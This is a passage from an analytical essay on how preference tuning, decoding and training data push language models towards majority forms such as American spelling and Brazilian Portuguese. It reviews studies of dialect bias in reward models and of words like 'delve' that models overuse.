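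That is case (a) with a different ending. Even if raters were completely indifferent to spelling, *colour* could still disappear.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is a general problem. It attributes such collapses to the goal of maximising average reward, whereas researchers often blame too little exploration or too weak a penalty. One plausible mechanism is that training can only strengthen answers that the model tries. A model that writes *color* three times as often as *colour* receives rewards for it three times as often, and once *colour* stops appearing in its attempts, training can no longer strengthen it.

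The formula also assumes that the model can represent any mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty favours narrow models when this is false. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model that mixes spellings gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time, and one that always writes *color* does so 100% of the time. Each acceptable answer earns a reward of 1. Starting from a 75/25 split between *color* and *colour*, always writing *color* incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/0.75), or 0.29β. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.029, which outweighs the 0.01 gain in reward, so the mixture scores higher. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.003, so always writing *color* scores higher. Always writing *colour* would incur nearly five times the penalty, so a collapse is more likely to end in the majority form. The paper's own prediction is only qualitative,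 but this example fits the direction of collapse in the Qwen experiment.

### Decoding and coincidence

Decoding, the step in which software picks words using the model's probabilities, can also favour the majority form. Its main setting is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples words with the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the odds, so a 75% share for *color* becomes 90%. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable word, so 75% becomes 100% and the 29% in case (c) becomes zero.

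Decoding has this effect on both base and tuned models. Comparing a base model sampled at temperature 1 with an assistant using greedy decoding could therefore make it seem that post-training had removed *colour*, when greedy decoding was the cause.

Greedy decoding affects moral views in the same way if the answer is a single word, such as "yes" or "no". In free text, it can even favour the minority view. Suppose 60% of a model's answers condemn gambling, split equally among three opening words, while the other 40% defend it and all open with a fourth word. The fourth word is the most probable, so greedy decoding always starts with the defence. Slocum and colleagues note more generally that adjusting the temperature word by word does not preserve the ranking of whole answers.

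Preference data can also favour American spelling by coincidence. Raters may ignore spelling, but if the better answers they saw were mostly in American English, *color* will appear more often in the winning answers. A reward model trained on those choices may then score American spelling itself more highly. If American answers win 60% of the pairs that differ in spelling, and the reward model treats this as entirely an effect of spelling, then at β = 0.1 training raises American spelling from a 75% share to 99.4%.

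A better reward model would reward the quality of the answers instead, but *color* could still become more common. Suppose that half of the base model's answers are good, and that it uses American spelling in 85% of the good ones and 65% of the poor ones. Tuning it to give only good answers would raise the American share from 75% to 85% without any reward for spelling. Moral views could shift in the same way if the best-written text on a subject mostly took one side.

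### What this predicts for a spelling test

For an ideally tuned model, amplification relative to the base model's proportions equals the raters' log-odds divided by β. That gives 0 for case (a), 2.0 for case (b), −2.0 for case (c) and 13.9 for case (d). When a developer tunes a model on both spelling and moral questions in one run, β is the same for both, and only the raters' split differs. Halving β would therefore double both amplification scores. This supports the weaker claim, that one process acts on both. It also leads to the testable prediction that the two scores should grow together as the penalty weakens, provided that the raters lean towards the majority form in each.

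The mathematics gives less support to the stronger claim that a model's spelling score predicts its moral score. Two developers could use the same β but have raters who lean 55% towards *color* at one and 55% towards *colour* at the other. Their models would have spelling scores of 2.0 and −2.0, yet both would turn an 80/20 moral split into near-unanimity. Small differences in raters' taste could therefore hide the differences in β that affect both scores. The calculation also treats each prompt separately, so it describes default collapse but not steerability loss.

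Spelling can give early warning only if training removes minority spellings before minority moral views. If raters care less about spelling than about moral questions, the opposite happens. With β at 0.1 and 55% of raters favouring *color*, a model still writes *colour* 4% of the time, when a moral view with 20% support has almost disappeared. A model that keeps some British spelling could therefore have lost many minority views already. The test should work better for moral questions on which raters are almost evenly divided, because the formula gives similar results for those and for spelling.

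## British and American spelling from training text to output

The effect of preference tuning on the spelling *colour* depends partly on how often the base model writes it. Researchers can measure this fairly directly by counting spellings in the training text, or by comparing the probabilities a model gives to *color* and *colour* in the same sentence. Nayeem and Rafiei did both, and also scored the models' finished answers. By their figures, at least half of the gap in probability between American and British spellings already exists in the base model, and post-training adds the rest.

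### Counting words in pretraining text

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British words from reference works and websites. In 1,538 pairs the words differ in spelling, and in the other 275 they are different words for the same thing, such as *elevator* and *lift*. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the pair's occurrences in each corpus, then averaged the shares. The average for spelling was 73% in Wikipedia, between 75% and 77% in four collections of web pages or mixed text, and 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The averages for vocabulary were lower, at 61% to 75%.

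These figures are approximate. Averaging over pairs gives *color* the same weight as the much rarer *esthetic*. Counting single words also doesn't distinguish between their meanings. Nayeem and Rafiei list *cheque* and *check* among their examples of spelling differences, but British writers also use *check* in phrases like *check your email*, and a simple word count would record that use as American.

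*Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023) used a different list, with 1,706 spelling pairs, and counted how often two listed words occurred in the same passage. Its counts imply that American forms make up about 80% of the total in C4, a large web corpus, and about 66% in Wikipedia. Nayeem and Rafiei's figures are 75% and 73%. A baseline for spelling can therefore shift by five to seven percentage points depending on the list and method.

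### Counting words in post-training data

Nayeem and Rafiei also audited 21 public datasets for post-training, which contain 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words. American forms account for 76% of them. The share is 75% in the 12 datasets for supervised fine-tuning and 81% in the nine for preference tuning, reward modelling and safety. Part of that difference comes from OpenOrca, which supplies over two fifths of the occurrences in the fine-tuning data and where only 72% of them are American. When every dataset is weighted equally, the shares are 79% and 81%.

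Averaged over pairs, American spelling reaches 89% in the post-training datasets, compared with 73% to 87% in the six pretraining corpora. The 76% for post-training data isn't comparable with these figures because it counts every occurrence and mixes spelling with vocabulary. Fine-tuning on the post-training datasets would teach a model to write *color* more often even if no rater preferred it.

Some of this text comes from other language models. WizardLM's Evol-Instruct, which a language model largely wrote, has the highest share of American spelling, at 90%. Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand, has the lowest, at 65%. OpenOrca's answers also come from language models, but it doesn't fit this pattern. Where the pattern holds, one model's American default can pass to the next without anyone choosing it.

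For preference tuning, the share of American spelling in a dataset matters less than whether raters prefer the answers that use it. If both answers in every comparison use *color*, the raters' choices contain no information about spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei report one share for each dataset and do not separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so their audit can't show whether raters' choices favour American spelling.

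### Tokenizers

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Developers build the list of possible tokens from a sample of text, so common words tend to become single tokens and rarer words need several. Nayeem and Rafiei compared nine tokenizers. Eight used more tokens for British spellings than for American ones, by 2.9% to 5.4%. The ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, used 0.7% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. When British and American English use different words for the same thing, all nine used more tokens for the British word, by 12.7% to 18.7%.

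A developer's home country is a poor guide to how its model handles British English, because developers often reuse tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a UK developer, but its tokenizer splits every word on Nayeem and Rafiei's list the same way GPT-4's does and gives the same IDs to all 100,256 tokens in GPT-4's base vocabulary.

An extra 5% of tokens for a small number of words is a minor handicap, and work on dialect suggests that tokenizers aren't the main problem there either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) made nine models process text one character at a time, which removes the uneven splitting. The models were still less accurate on reasoning problems in African American English than in standard American English, and the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. However, these models had been trained with their usual tokenizers, so the test doesn't show how models trained with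 a different tokenizer from the start would perform.

### The extra cost of predicting a British form

Nayeem and Rafiei compared the spellings themselves using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". Two other templates began "This sentence uses the word" and "The document contains the term". They scored each sentence by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it and dividing by the number of tokens, so a higher score means a less likely sentence. They kept only the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that a difference in score could not come from the tokenizer splitting *colour* into more pieces than *color*.

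The test covered five families of open models, each with a base version and a post-trained version. The table shows how much lower the log probability per token is for the British sentence than for the American one. The last two columns convert this gap into how often the model would produce the American spelling if it could output only these two sentences, assuming each is seven tokens long. For the Llama base model, the total gap is 7 × 0.189, or 1.32, which corresponds to odds of 3.8 to 1 for the American form.

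| Model family | Extra cost, base | Extra cost, post-trained | American share, base | American share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.189 | 0.264 | 79% | 86% |
| StableLM-2 (1.6B) | 0.210 | 0.400 | 81% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 0.213 | 0.234 | 82% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.226 | 0.340 | 83% | 92% |
| Falcon3 (7B) | 0.303 | 0.420 | 89% | 95% |

All ten models gave the British form a lower probability than the American one, and the gap was wider after post-training in all five families. The gap in the base model was already 52% (StableLM) to 91% (Ministral) of its final size. The converted shares for the base models, 79% to 89%, are close to the 73% to 87% in the pretraining corpora, as expected of models trained to match their text. The conversion is too rough for a closer comparison.

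Under the tuning formula, a slight preference among raters could explain post-training's contribution. If all of that contribution came from preference tuning at β = 0.1, Ministral's change would require only 50.4% of raters to favour the American form, and StableLM's would require 53.3%. Raters who barely notice spelling could produce such a preference, as could raters who ignore it, if the better answers happened to be in American English slightly more often.

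Alternatively, post-training may have sharpened all of the models' probabilities, as a lower temperature does. Sharpening multiplies whatever lead a word already has, and Llama's gap did grow by 40%. Researchers could check this by running the same test on pairs with no regional association, such as *begin* and *start*. If those gaps also grew by about 40%, the cause would be general, and minority moral views would probably become less likely too. If only British spellings became less likely, the cause would be specific to spelling, and the result would be much less informative about anything else.

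Nayeem and Rafiei warn that their comparison doesn't isolate any one part of post-training. The two versions of each model differ in everything the developers did after pretraining, so supervised fine-tuning alone could have widened the gap. The models are also much smaller than leading assistants, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). People rarely write sentences like "The word is colour". Real text usually has other clues to the writer's spelling, which these templates exclude by design.

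Every model gave the British form a lower probability than the American form in 100% of the sentence pairs, which is odd because some British spellings are common in American writing. Nayeem and Rafiei themselves found that pairs like *catalog* and *catalogue* were fairly balanced in the pretraining text, so at least a few pairs should favour the British form. For the post-trained StableLM, the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.27 around the average gap of 0.40. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 7% of the 2,350 pairs, or some 160, would favour the British form. Perhaps Nayeem and Rafiei's quality filter removed the balanced pairs, or perhaps something in the templates makes any British form less probable. A list of the gaps for individual words would help to show which. Until then, the finding that the models favour American forms overall is more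 credible than the finding that they do so in every pair.

### Which stage of post-training is responsible?

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage. Most developers don't release these copies, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo and Tülu models. Several studies have used them to track how varied a model's answers are, though they measured variety in general and not British spelling.

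*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3. It compared two lines of the model that had the same kinds of training but different data. In the "Think" line, which learned from the step-by-step reasoning of two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning and DPO removed another 4%. In the "Instruct" line, which had more varied sources, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO removed 23%. The final models had lost about the same amount, so the data seems to affect when variety is lost more than how much is lost.

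Model size may also affect which training stage narrows a model's output more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely the older OLMo-2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread by 42% and DPO by 21% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Preference tuning can also make different models' answers more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 and found that the average distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. Later reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly, to 0.164.

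The most worrying result for a spelling test comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who found that the variety of words and phrases generally held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell. When Olmo's Think model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If the same happens with opinions, a model's language could stay varied while the views it expresses narrow. But the evidence is mixed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared answers of similar length from OLMo-2 and found that variety fell at every stage, and a measure of varied wording also fell. Neither measure of wording is much use for studying spelling, because a model with a large vocabulary can still write *color* every time.

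Researchers could find where the gap widens by running Nayeem and Rafiei's sentence pairs on each released version of Olmo 3. This experiment has not been done, but it would take little compute.

### What the models write by default

To score finished answers, Nayeem and Rafiei designed DIALIGN, a four-step measure that also covers grammar and turns of phrase.

1. Take every run of two to five consecutive words in the text, and discard those that contain a name or consist only of very common words such as "of the".
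2. Look up how often each remaining phrase appears in American and in British books published between 1950 and 2022, using Google Books, and drop any phrase that is missing from either.
3. Weigh the evidence from each phrase. The weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, multiplied by the difference between the frequencies divided by their sum. If the phrase contains a word from the list of 1,813 pairs, multiply by 1.5.
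4. Add up the American evidence and the British evidence separately. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of the two, and the text gets the label of the larger total.

A phrase eight times as common in American books as in British ones contributes 3 × 7/9, or about 2.3, to the American total. A phrase only twice as common contributes 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33. Nayeem and Rafiei tested the method on 1,500 short news passages, half from the BBC's coverage of England and half from the American site HuffPost, and it labeled 93% of them correctly. The two outlets also cover different subjects, which may have made the task easier, since phrases like "county council" and "sheriff's office" help identify a passage's origin without showing much about the writer's spelling.

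Nayeem and Rafiei then gave ten models 300 encyclopedic questions and 300 conversational ones from Reddit, and asked for 50-word answers. Depending on the model, 69% to 79% of the encyclopedic answers and 66% to 77% of the conversational ones got the American label. With 300 questions, sampling error is about five points in either direction, so chance could explain many of the differences between models.

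The pretraining corpora had similar shares. When Nayeem and Rafiei applied DIALIGN to 10,000 documents from each corpus, it labeled 72% to 80% of them American. The corpus and output figures are both shares of whole texts, so they are comparable, although most documents are much longer than 50 words. Measured against C4, which is 74% American, amplification on the encyclopedic questions ranges from −0.21 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.30 for GPT-4o, and the average model is almost exactly proportional.

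But British spelling could have disappeared from these answers without much effect on the score. Many 50-word answers contain no word with two spellings, and Nayeem and Rafiei made such words less likely by removing every question that contained a word from their list. Suppose that 30% of answers contain such a word, the model always picks the American spelling, and these answers all get the American label. If 65% of the remaining answers also get it because of other phrases, the overall share is about 76%. That share would look proportional even though the model never used a British spelling.

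Nayeem and Rafiei used greedy decoding, so a model that gives *color* a 75% probability should write it every time. In the sentence test, StableLM-2 and Falcon3 gave the American spelling a higher probability in every pair, yet about a quarter of their answers in the question test were labeled British. Most of those labels probably came from phrases that have nothing to do with spelling.

An older study that recorded spelling separately did find a large shift. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 messages from Reddit forums for British cities. Two reviewers classified the spelling of each message and reply as American, British or neither. British spelling was 40 percentage points less common in the replies than in the messages, and American spelling was 29 points more common. The two figures differ because some replies had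 no distinctive spellings. The model is several generations old and the sample is small, but the model often didn't use British spelling even when replying to messages that used it.

DIALIGN is therefore a poor choice for testing whether spelling predicts the treatment of moral views. A simpler test would measure spelling directly by counting only words with different British and American spellings, in answers long enough to contain several.

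### Keeping to a spelling once it has begun

A passage that contains *flavour* will probably contain *harbour* rather than *harbor*, and a good text predictor's probabilities should reflect that. Nielsen and colleagues tested this in T5 and GPT-2, two models from 2019 that predate the preference tuning of today's assistants. They put pairs of words into sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, harbour, and tree", then compared the probabilities of the two spellings of the second word. They used 16,028 word pairs in 29 templates. In half of the tests the two words were next to each other, and in the other half ten neutral words separated them.

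The table shows how often the second word used the same regional spelling as the first. The figures are average probabilities for the models and proportions in real passages for the training text. OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

| | American first, adjacent | American first, apart | British first, adjacent | British first, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 86% | 83% | 61% | 52% |
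| C4 (T5's training text) | 91% | 93% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 87% | 83% | 64% | 51% |
| OpenWebText | 95% | 95% | 66% | 72% |

Right after a British word, both models were about as consistent as their training text. Ten words later, they chose the British spelling close to half the time, although in the text a British spelling was still followed by another more than 70% of the time. They were much more consistent after an American spelling. British spelling therefore became less common in these models' output even without raters' influence, because the models made too little use of an earlier clue and defaulted to the more common form. The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, since a real passage usually contains many clues to the writer's spelling and a template contains one.

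Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether T5 had learned general rules, for example that writers who use *-our* endings also use *-re* endings. They invented ten words with a British and an American version, such as *mentre* and *menter*. T5 gave the British version a 44% probability after a real British word and 32% after an American one. The British word raised the probability, but the American version was still more likely. T5 seems to have learned British spelling mostly one word at a time. A model that learns this way could use the British spelling of *colour* but not of *manoeuvre*, so a spelling test needs to cover many words, including uncommon ones.

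## Other dialects and written standards, and the influence of the raters

British spelling is in a fairly strong position for a minority form, since it makes up about a quarter of the relevant words in most training text and is accepted as correct in Britain. Other minority forms are much rarer, carry a stigma or have legal protection. If only frequency in the training text mattered, models would replace these forms with more common ones roughly in proportion to their rarity. That prediction is reasonably accurate for Portuguese but poor for some English words that were rare until chatbots made them common.

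### European and Brazilian Portuguese

Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, and Brazilian text dominates the Portuguese part of large training corpora. Brazilian and European Portuguese differ in spelling, grammar and vocabulary. A bus, for example, is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal.

Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, tested 20 models on 74 conversations about everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. Two language experts wrote the users' side so that it favoured neither Brazilian nor European Portuguese. Each model replied once without being told which variety to use, once when asked for Brazilian Portuguese and once when asked for European. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the replies, and the published scores run from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). On a sample of 200 replies, its ratings agreed with the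 experts' about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

| Model | No request | European Portuguese requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (built for Brazil) | 8 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 18 | 23 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 100 |
| AMALIA 9B (built for Portugal) | 91 | 96 |

Without a request, 16 of the 20 models scored about 35 or less, as expected from the mix of training text. Two attempts to build a model for Portugal also suggest that pretraining matters. AMALIA's developers used European Portuguese in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the model writes it by default. Gervásio 8B's developers only fine-tuned a Llama model for Portugal, and it scored 13, the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

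Frequency doesn't explain why some of the newer models are close to the middle. Perhaps the developers changed the mix of data. Two separate classifiers gave Gemini 56 and 63, so its score is not just a result of rating itself. A score near 50 is also ambiguous, since a model could write half of its replies in each variety or mix the two in every reply, so these scores can't be converted into a measure of amplification.

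OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 14B both default to Brazilian Portuguese, but only Ministral switches to European Portuguese when asked. The models that complied poorly at first also tended to drift back towards Brazilian Portuguese over the next two replies, so a test of steerability needs more than one reply. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) used the same conversations on an earlier set of models and found that only AMALIA, EuroLLM and Gemma consistently wrote European Portuguese on request.

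### Minority standards with official backing

Mainland China writes Chinese in simplified characters and Taiwan in traditional ones, and the two also use different words for many things, such as a computer mouse (*shubiao* on the mainland, *huashu* in Taiwan). Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, gave 11 models the definitions of 110 such things and asked for the word. The script of the question showed which region's word to use. Ten of the models were correct significantly more often in simplified characters, including Taiwan-LLM, whose developers trained it mainly on traditional text. Breeze, another model built for Taiwan, did about equally well in both. All 11 gave the other region's word more often when asked in traditional characters than in simplified ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a shortage of training text containing the Taiwanese terms.

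The same models also had to choose an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, with no other information about the candidates. Most of them favoured the Taiwanese names, the opposite of what one would have predicted from their vocabulary scores. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the models' preferences for particular characters and to differences in how tokenizers split the two scripts. Choosing an employee is not the same as expressing a moral view, but it is closer to that than naming a computer mouse is, so the result is a reason not to assume that a regional bias in language carries over to other judgments.

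Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. According to *NorEval* (2025), an estimated 10 to 15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk, but the law requires at least 25% of written public service information to be in it. A model's use of Nynorsk can therefore be compared with either the population share or the legal minimum. If 12% of the population used Nynorsk, a model that wrote 12% of its answers in it would have an amplification of zero relative to the population and 0.89 relative to the legal minimum.

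Norwegian models can read Nynorsk well. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) tested six models on a multiple-choice quiz in Nynorsk and Bokmål, with five wordings of the prompt. Accuracy was higher in Nynorsk in 27 of the 30 comparisons, and the best result was 72%, against 64% for the same model and wording in Bokmål. The Nynorsk questions may have been easier. A model can also understand a standard without ever writing it, so the quiz doesn't settle whether legal protection prevents flattening. To find out, researchers could ask questions in a neutral language such as English, request answers "in Norwegian", and count how many are in Nynorsk.

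In Arabic, the gap between how most people speak and how most text is written is wider. Almost all Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic, the language of formal writing, at school. The standard is therefore the majority form in most written corpora, even though almost nobody speaks it natively. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes a shared task, a competition on common data, in which teams adapted models to write several of these dialects. The organisers scored translation quality separately from whether the output was in the requested dialect. Studies of English dialects need to score the two separately as well, because a fluent answer in standard English can otherwise hide a failure to produce the dialect.

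### Does accuracy follow the amount of text?

Spanish has 21 national varieties to compare, so it should be a better test of frequency than any single pair. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) used a database in which local linguists had marked the common words for 934 things in each country. A car is usually a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America. Ten models answered questions as though they came from a given country. Yes–no questions asked whether they would normally use a particular word, and multiple-choice questions asked them to pick every word they would use from a list. Kawasaki scored the multiple-choice answers by their overlap with the linguists' choices, adjusted so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

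Spain got the highest score from eight models in the yes–no format and nine in the multiple-choice format. Only about a tenth of native Spanish speakers live there, but it supplies far more web text than any other country, with 49 billion tokens in the corpus that Kawasaki used as a guide. Argentina comes second with 13 billion.

Apart from Spain, the amount of text from a country is a poor guide to its scores. Chile has the fourth-largest collection, at 6.6 billion tokens, yet all ten models had their lowest multiple-choice score on it. Equatorial Guinea has the smallest, at 20 million tokens, yet its average score was the third highest in the multiple-choice format and the lowest in the yes–no format. Kawasaki suggests that the vocabulary Equatorial Guinea shares with Spain helps a model choose from a list, while answering a yes–no question about a single word depends more on having seen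 text from the country. In regressions, the yes–no scores were more strongly associated with the amount of text, and the multiple-choice scores with how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's.

The second association is shaky. Spain scored highest and is, by definition, at zero distance from itself, while every other country is at least 0.54 away on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 21 countries, one such point can produce much of a trend. Neither vocabulary nor the amount of text explains why Costa Rica scored higher than Cuba (0.27 against 0.24, averaged over the ten models). Cuba's vocabulary is the closest to Spain's, while Costa Rica's is the second most distant, and Cuba has three times as much text as Costa Rica.

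Chile's low scores may be due more to the database than to the models. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.50 for Spain, with the stronger models well ahead, but all fell between 0.13 and 0.15 for Chile. If Chilean words were merely less familiar, the stronger models should have recognised more of them. Uniformly low scores could also come from unusual labelling by the Chilean annotators, and Kawasaki accepts that annotation quirks may have contributed to the differences between countries.

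The study tests whether models recognise regional words, but not whether they use them. A model could recognise *auto* as the Argentine word for a car and still write *coche* to an Argentine user.

### African American Language in reward models

The minority forms discussed so far are considered respectable somewhere. African American Language, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, has its own consistent grammar, but many outsiders hear it as bad English or even offensive. If raters share that attitude, a reward model can learn it.

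Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American Language, using one set of rules for grammar and another for pronunciation spellings. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model preferred a refusal, but when the prompt and answers were in dialect, it preferred an answer that gave a PIN. Dialect can therefore sometimes change how a reward model judges the ethics of an answer.

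Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same answer in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When the prompt was in dialect, they still scored a reply in standard English higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a language model on these scores would push it to answer dialect speakers in standard English (whether speakers want their dialect mirrored is a separate question).

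These penalties may be too large, because the conversion rules produced some odd text. One answer reads "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and others contain spellings such as "infermation" and "uploat". A reward model could give these low scores because they are garbled, without any bias against the dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which the dialect text came from real speakers, six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no significant difference. This comparison is also imperfect, because most of the texts were tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt. Overall, there is good evidence that reward models penalise text converted into dialect by rules, but much weaker evidence that they penalise dialect written by real speakers.

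Even if the penalty were firmly established, stigma might not be the cause. Mire and colleagues found that African American Language is rare in the public datasets used to train these reward models, so low scores could come from that rarity or from raters looking down on the dialect. Comparing the dialect with an equally rare but respected style would help to separate the two explanations, because rarity could not explain a penalty that fell only on the dialect.

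### Words that became more common after tuning

Before chatbots, *delve* was uncommon even in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including *delve*, *intricate* and *underscore*, whose use in medical abstracts rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious explanation, and which GPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text than in the model's abstracts. If the training text resembled these sources, the model was not simply copying its word frequencies.

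In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the stage of training responsible for the overuse of certain words. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. Post-training raised the frequency of *nuanced* from 0.6 to 51 occurrences per million words, and that of *underscore* from 4 to 125.

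Supervised fine-tuning could have caused this without raters, so Juzek and Ward tested the raters' role directly. Their first experiment, with 201 participants in India, was inconclusive. Participants significantly preferred abstracts without the overused words when the alternative had *delve* in its first sentence, possibly because they already associated that word with ChatGPT.

In the second, better-designed experiment, Llama wrote hundreds of versions of an abstract for each of 30 topics, and the researchers paired one containing many of the overused words with another of similar length containing few. They left out *delve* and other well-known examples. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire. After excluding almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039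 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their test treats all ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 49% to 55.5% and includes an even split. They report a tiny p-value for that model because they compared the preference with zero, when they should have compared it with 50%.

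A preference this slight, if real, would be enough to explain the increases. For an ideally tuned model, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. A 29-fold rise, like that of *underscore*, would need a β of about 0.03, which is within the usual range. But the 52.4% is for abstracts that differ in many words at once, so the preference for any single word is probably smaller. *Nuanced* fits the explanation worst, because it had the largest rise of any word, yet raters chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained *nuanced*.

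Other features of style also suggest that tuning can favour a minority form. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that raters reward the phrase *rather than*, but a different clause of the same length earned most of the same gain, so they may have been rewarding length. The effect of tuning can also differ between developers. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 14 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from an OpenAI model, whereas the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.5 before post-training to zero after it, although the 0.5 is based on only four dashes.

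Tuning doesn't seem to remove much of a model's vocabulary, even if it makes the model use some words far more often. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) measured how many words models could produce under various sampling settings. The average was 0.740 for base models and 0.728 for tuned ones.

### Did African annotators teach models to "delve"?

One popular explanation is that the overused words came from the raters' own English. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises the journalist Alex Hern's suggestion that companies such as OpenAI hire annotators in countries like Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and that the models learned this vocabulary from them. This hypothesis about which raters mattered could be false even if raters' preferences did cause the overuse.

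The best evidence for the raters' influence is indirect. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Between their releases, the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria. Chooi measured how closely each model's two-word sequences matched samples of Nigerian and American English. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as *it's*, as formal Nigerian writing tends to.

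Chooi infers, without direct confirmation, that Meta used Scale AI's annotators. The Nigerian sample was entirely written English, while the American one covered a wider range, so a move "towards Nigerian English" could just be a move towards formal prose. The models also differed in size and probably in much of their fine-tuning data.

The counts for *delve* itself are tiny. It appeared five times in Chooi's 400,000 words of Nigerian English and 22 times in 7 million words of American English, so the Nigerian rate was about four times the American one. Five occurrences could come from one or two writers. The tuned Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used the word 12 times, compared with seven for the tuned Llama 2. Chooi doesn't claim to have settled the question.

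Larger collections of text count against the hypothesis. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a corpus of online news and found *delve into* most often in several Asian varieties, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, rather than in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. Juzek and Ward found no variety in which the overused words were especially common, although their samples had only about a million words each. These findings leave Hern's claim with little support, but they don't rule it out, because it was about Nigerian business English, which news doesn't represent well.

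The overuse of certain words could also come from the raters' age or from the rating work. Juzek and Ward point out that annotators tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more popular. Annotators skimming unfamiliar text may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Whatever influence Nigerian raters had, the models did not learn to write Nigerian English well from it. In an experiment Ugwuanyi describes, ChatGPT drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin when asked for an academic abstract in Nigerian English.

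### Frequency, stigma or taste

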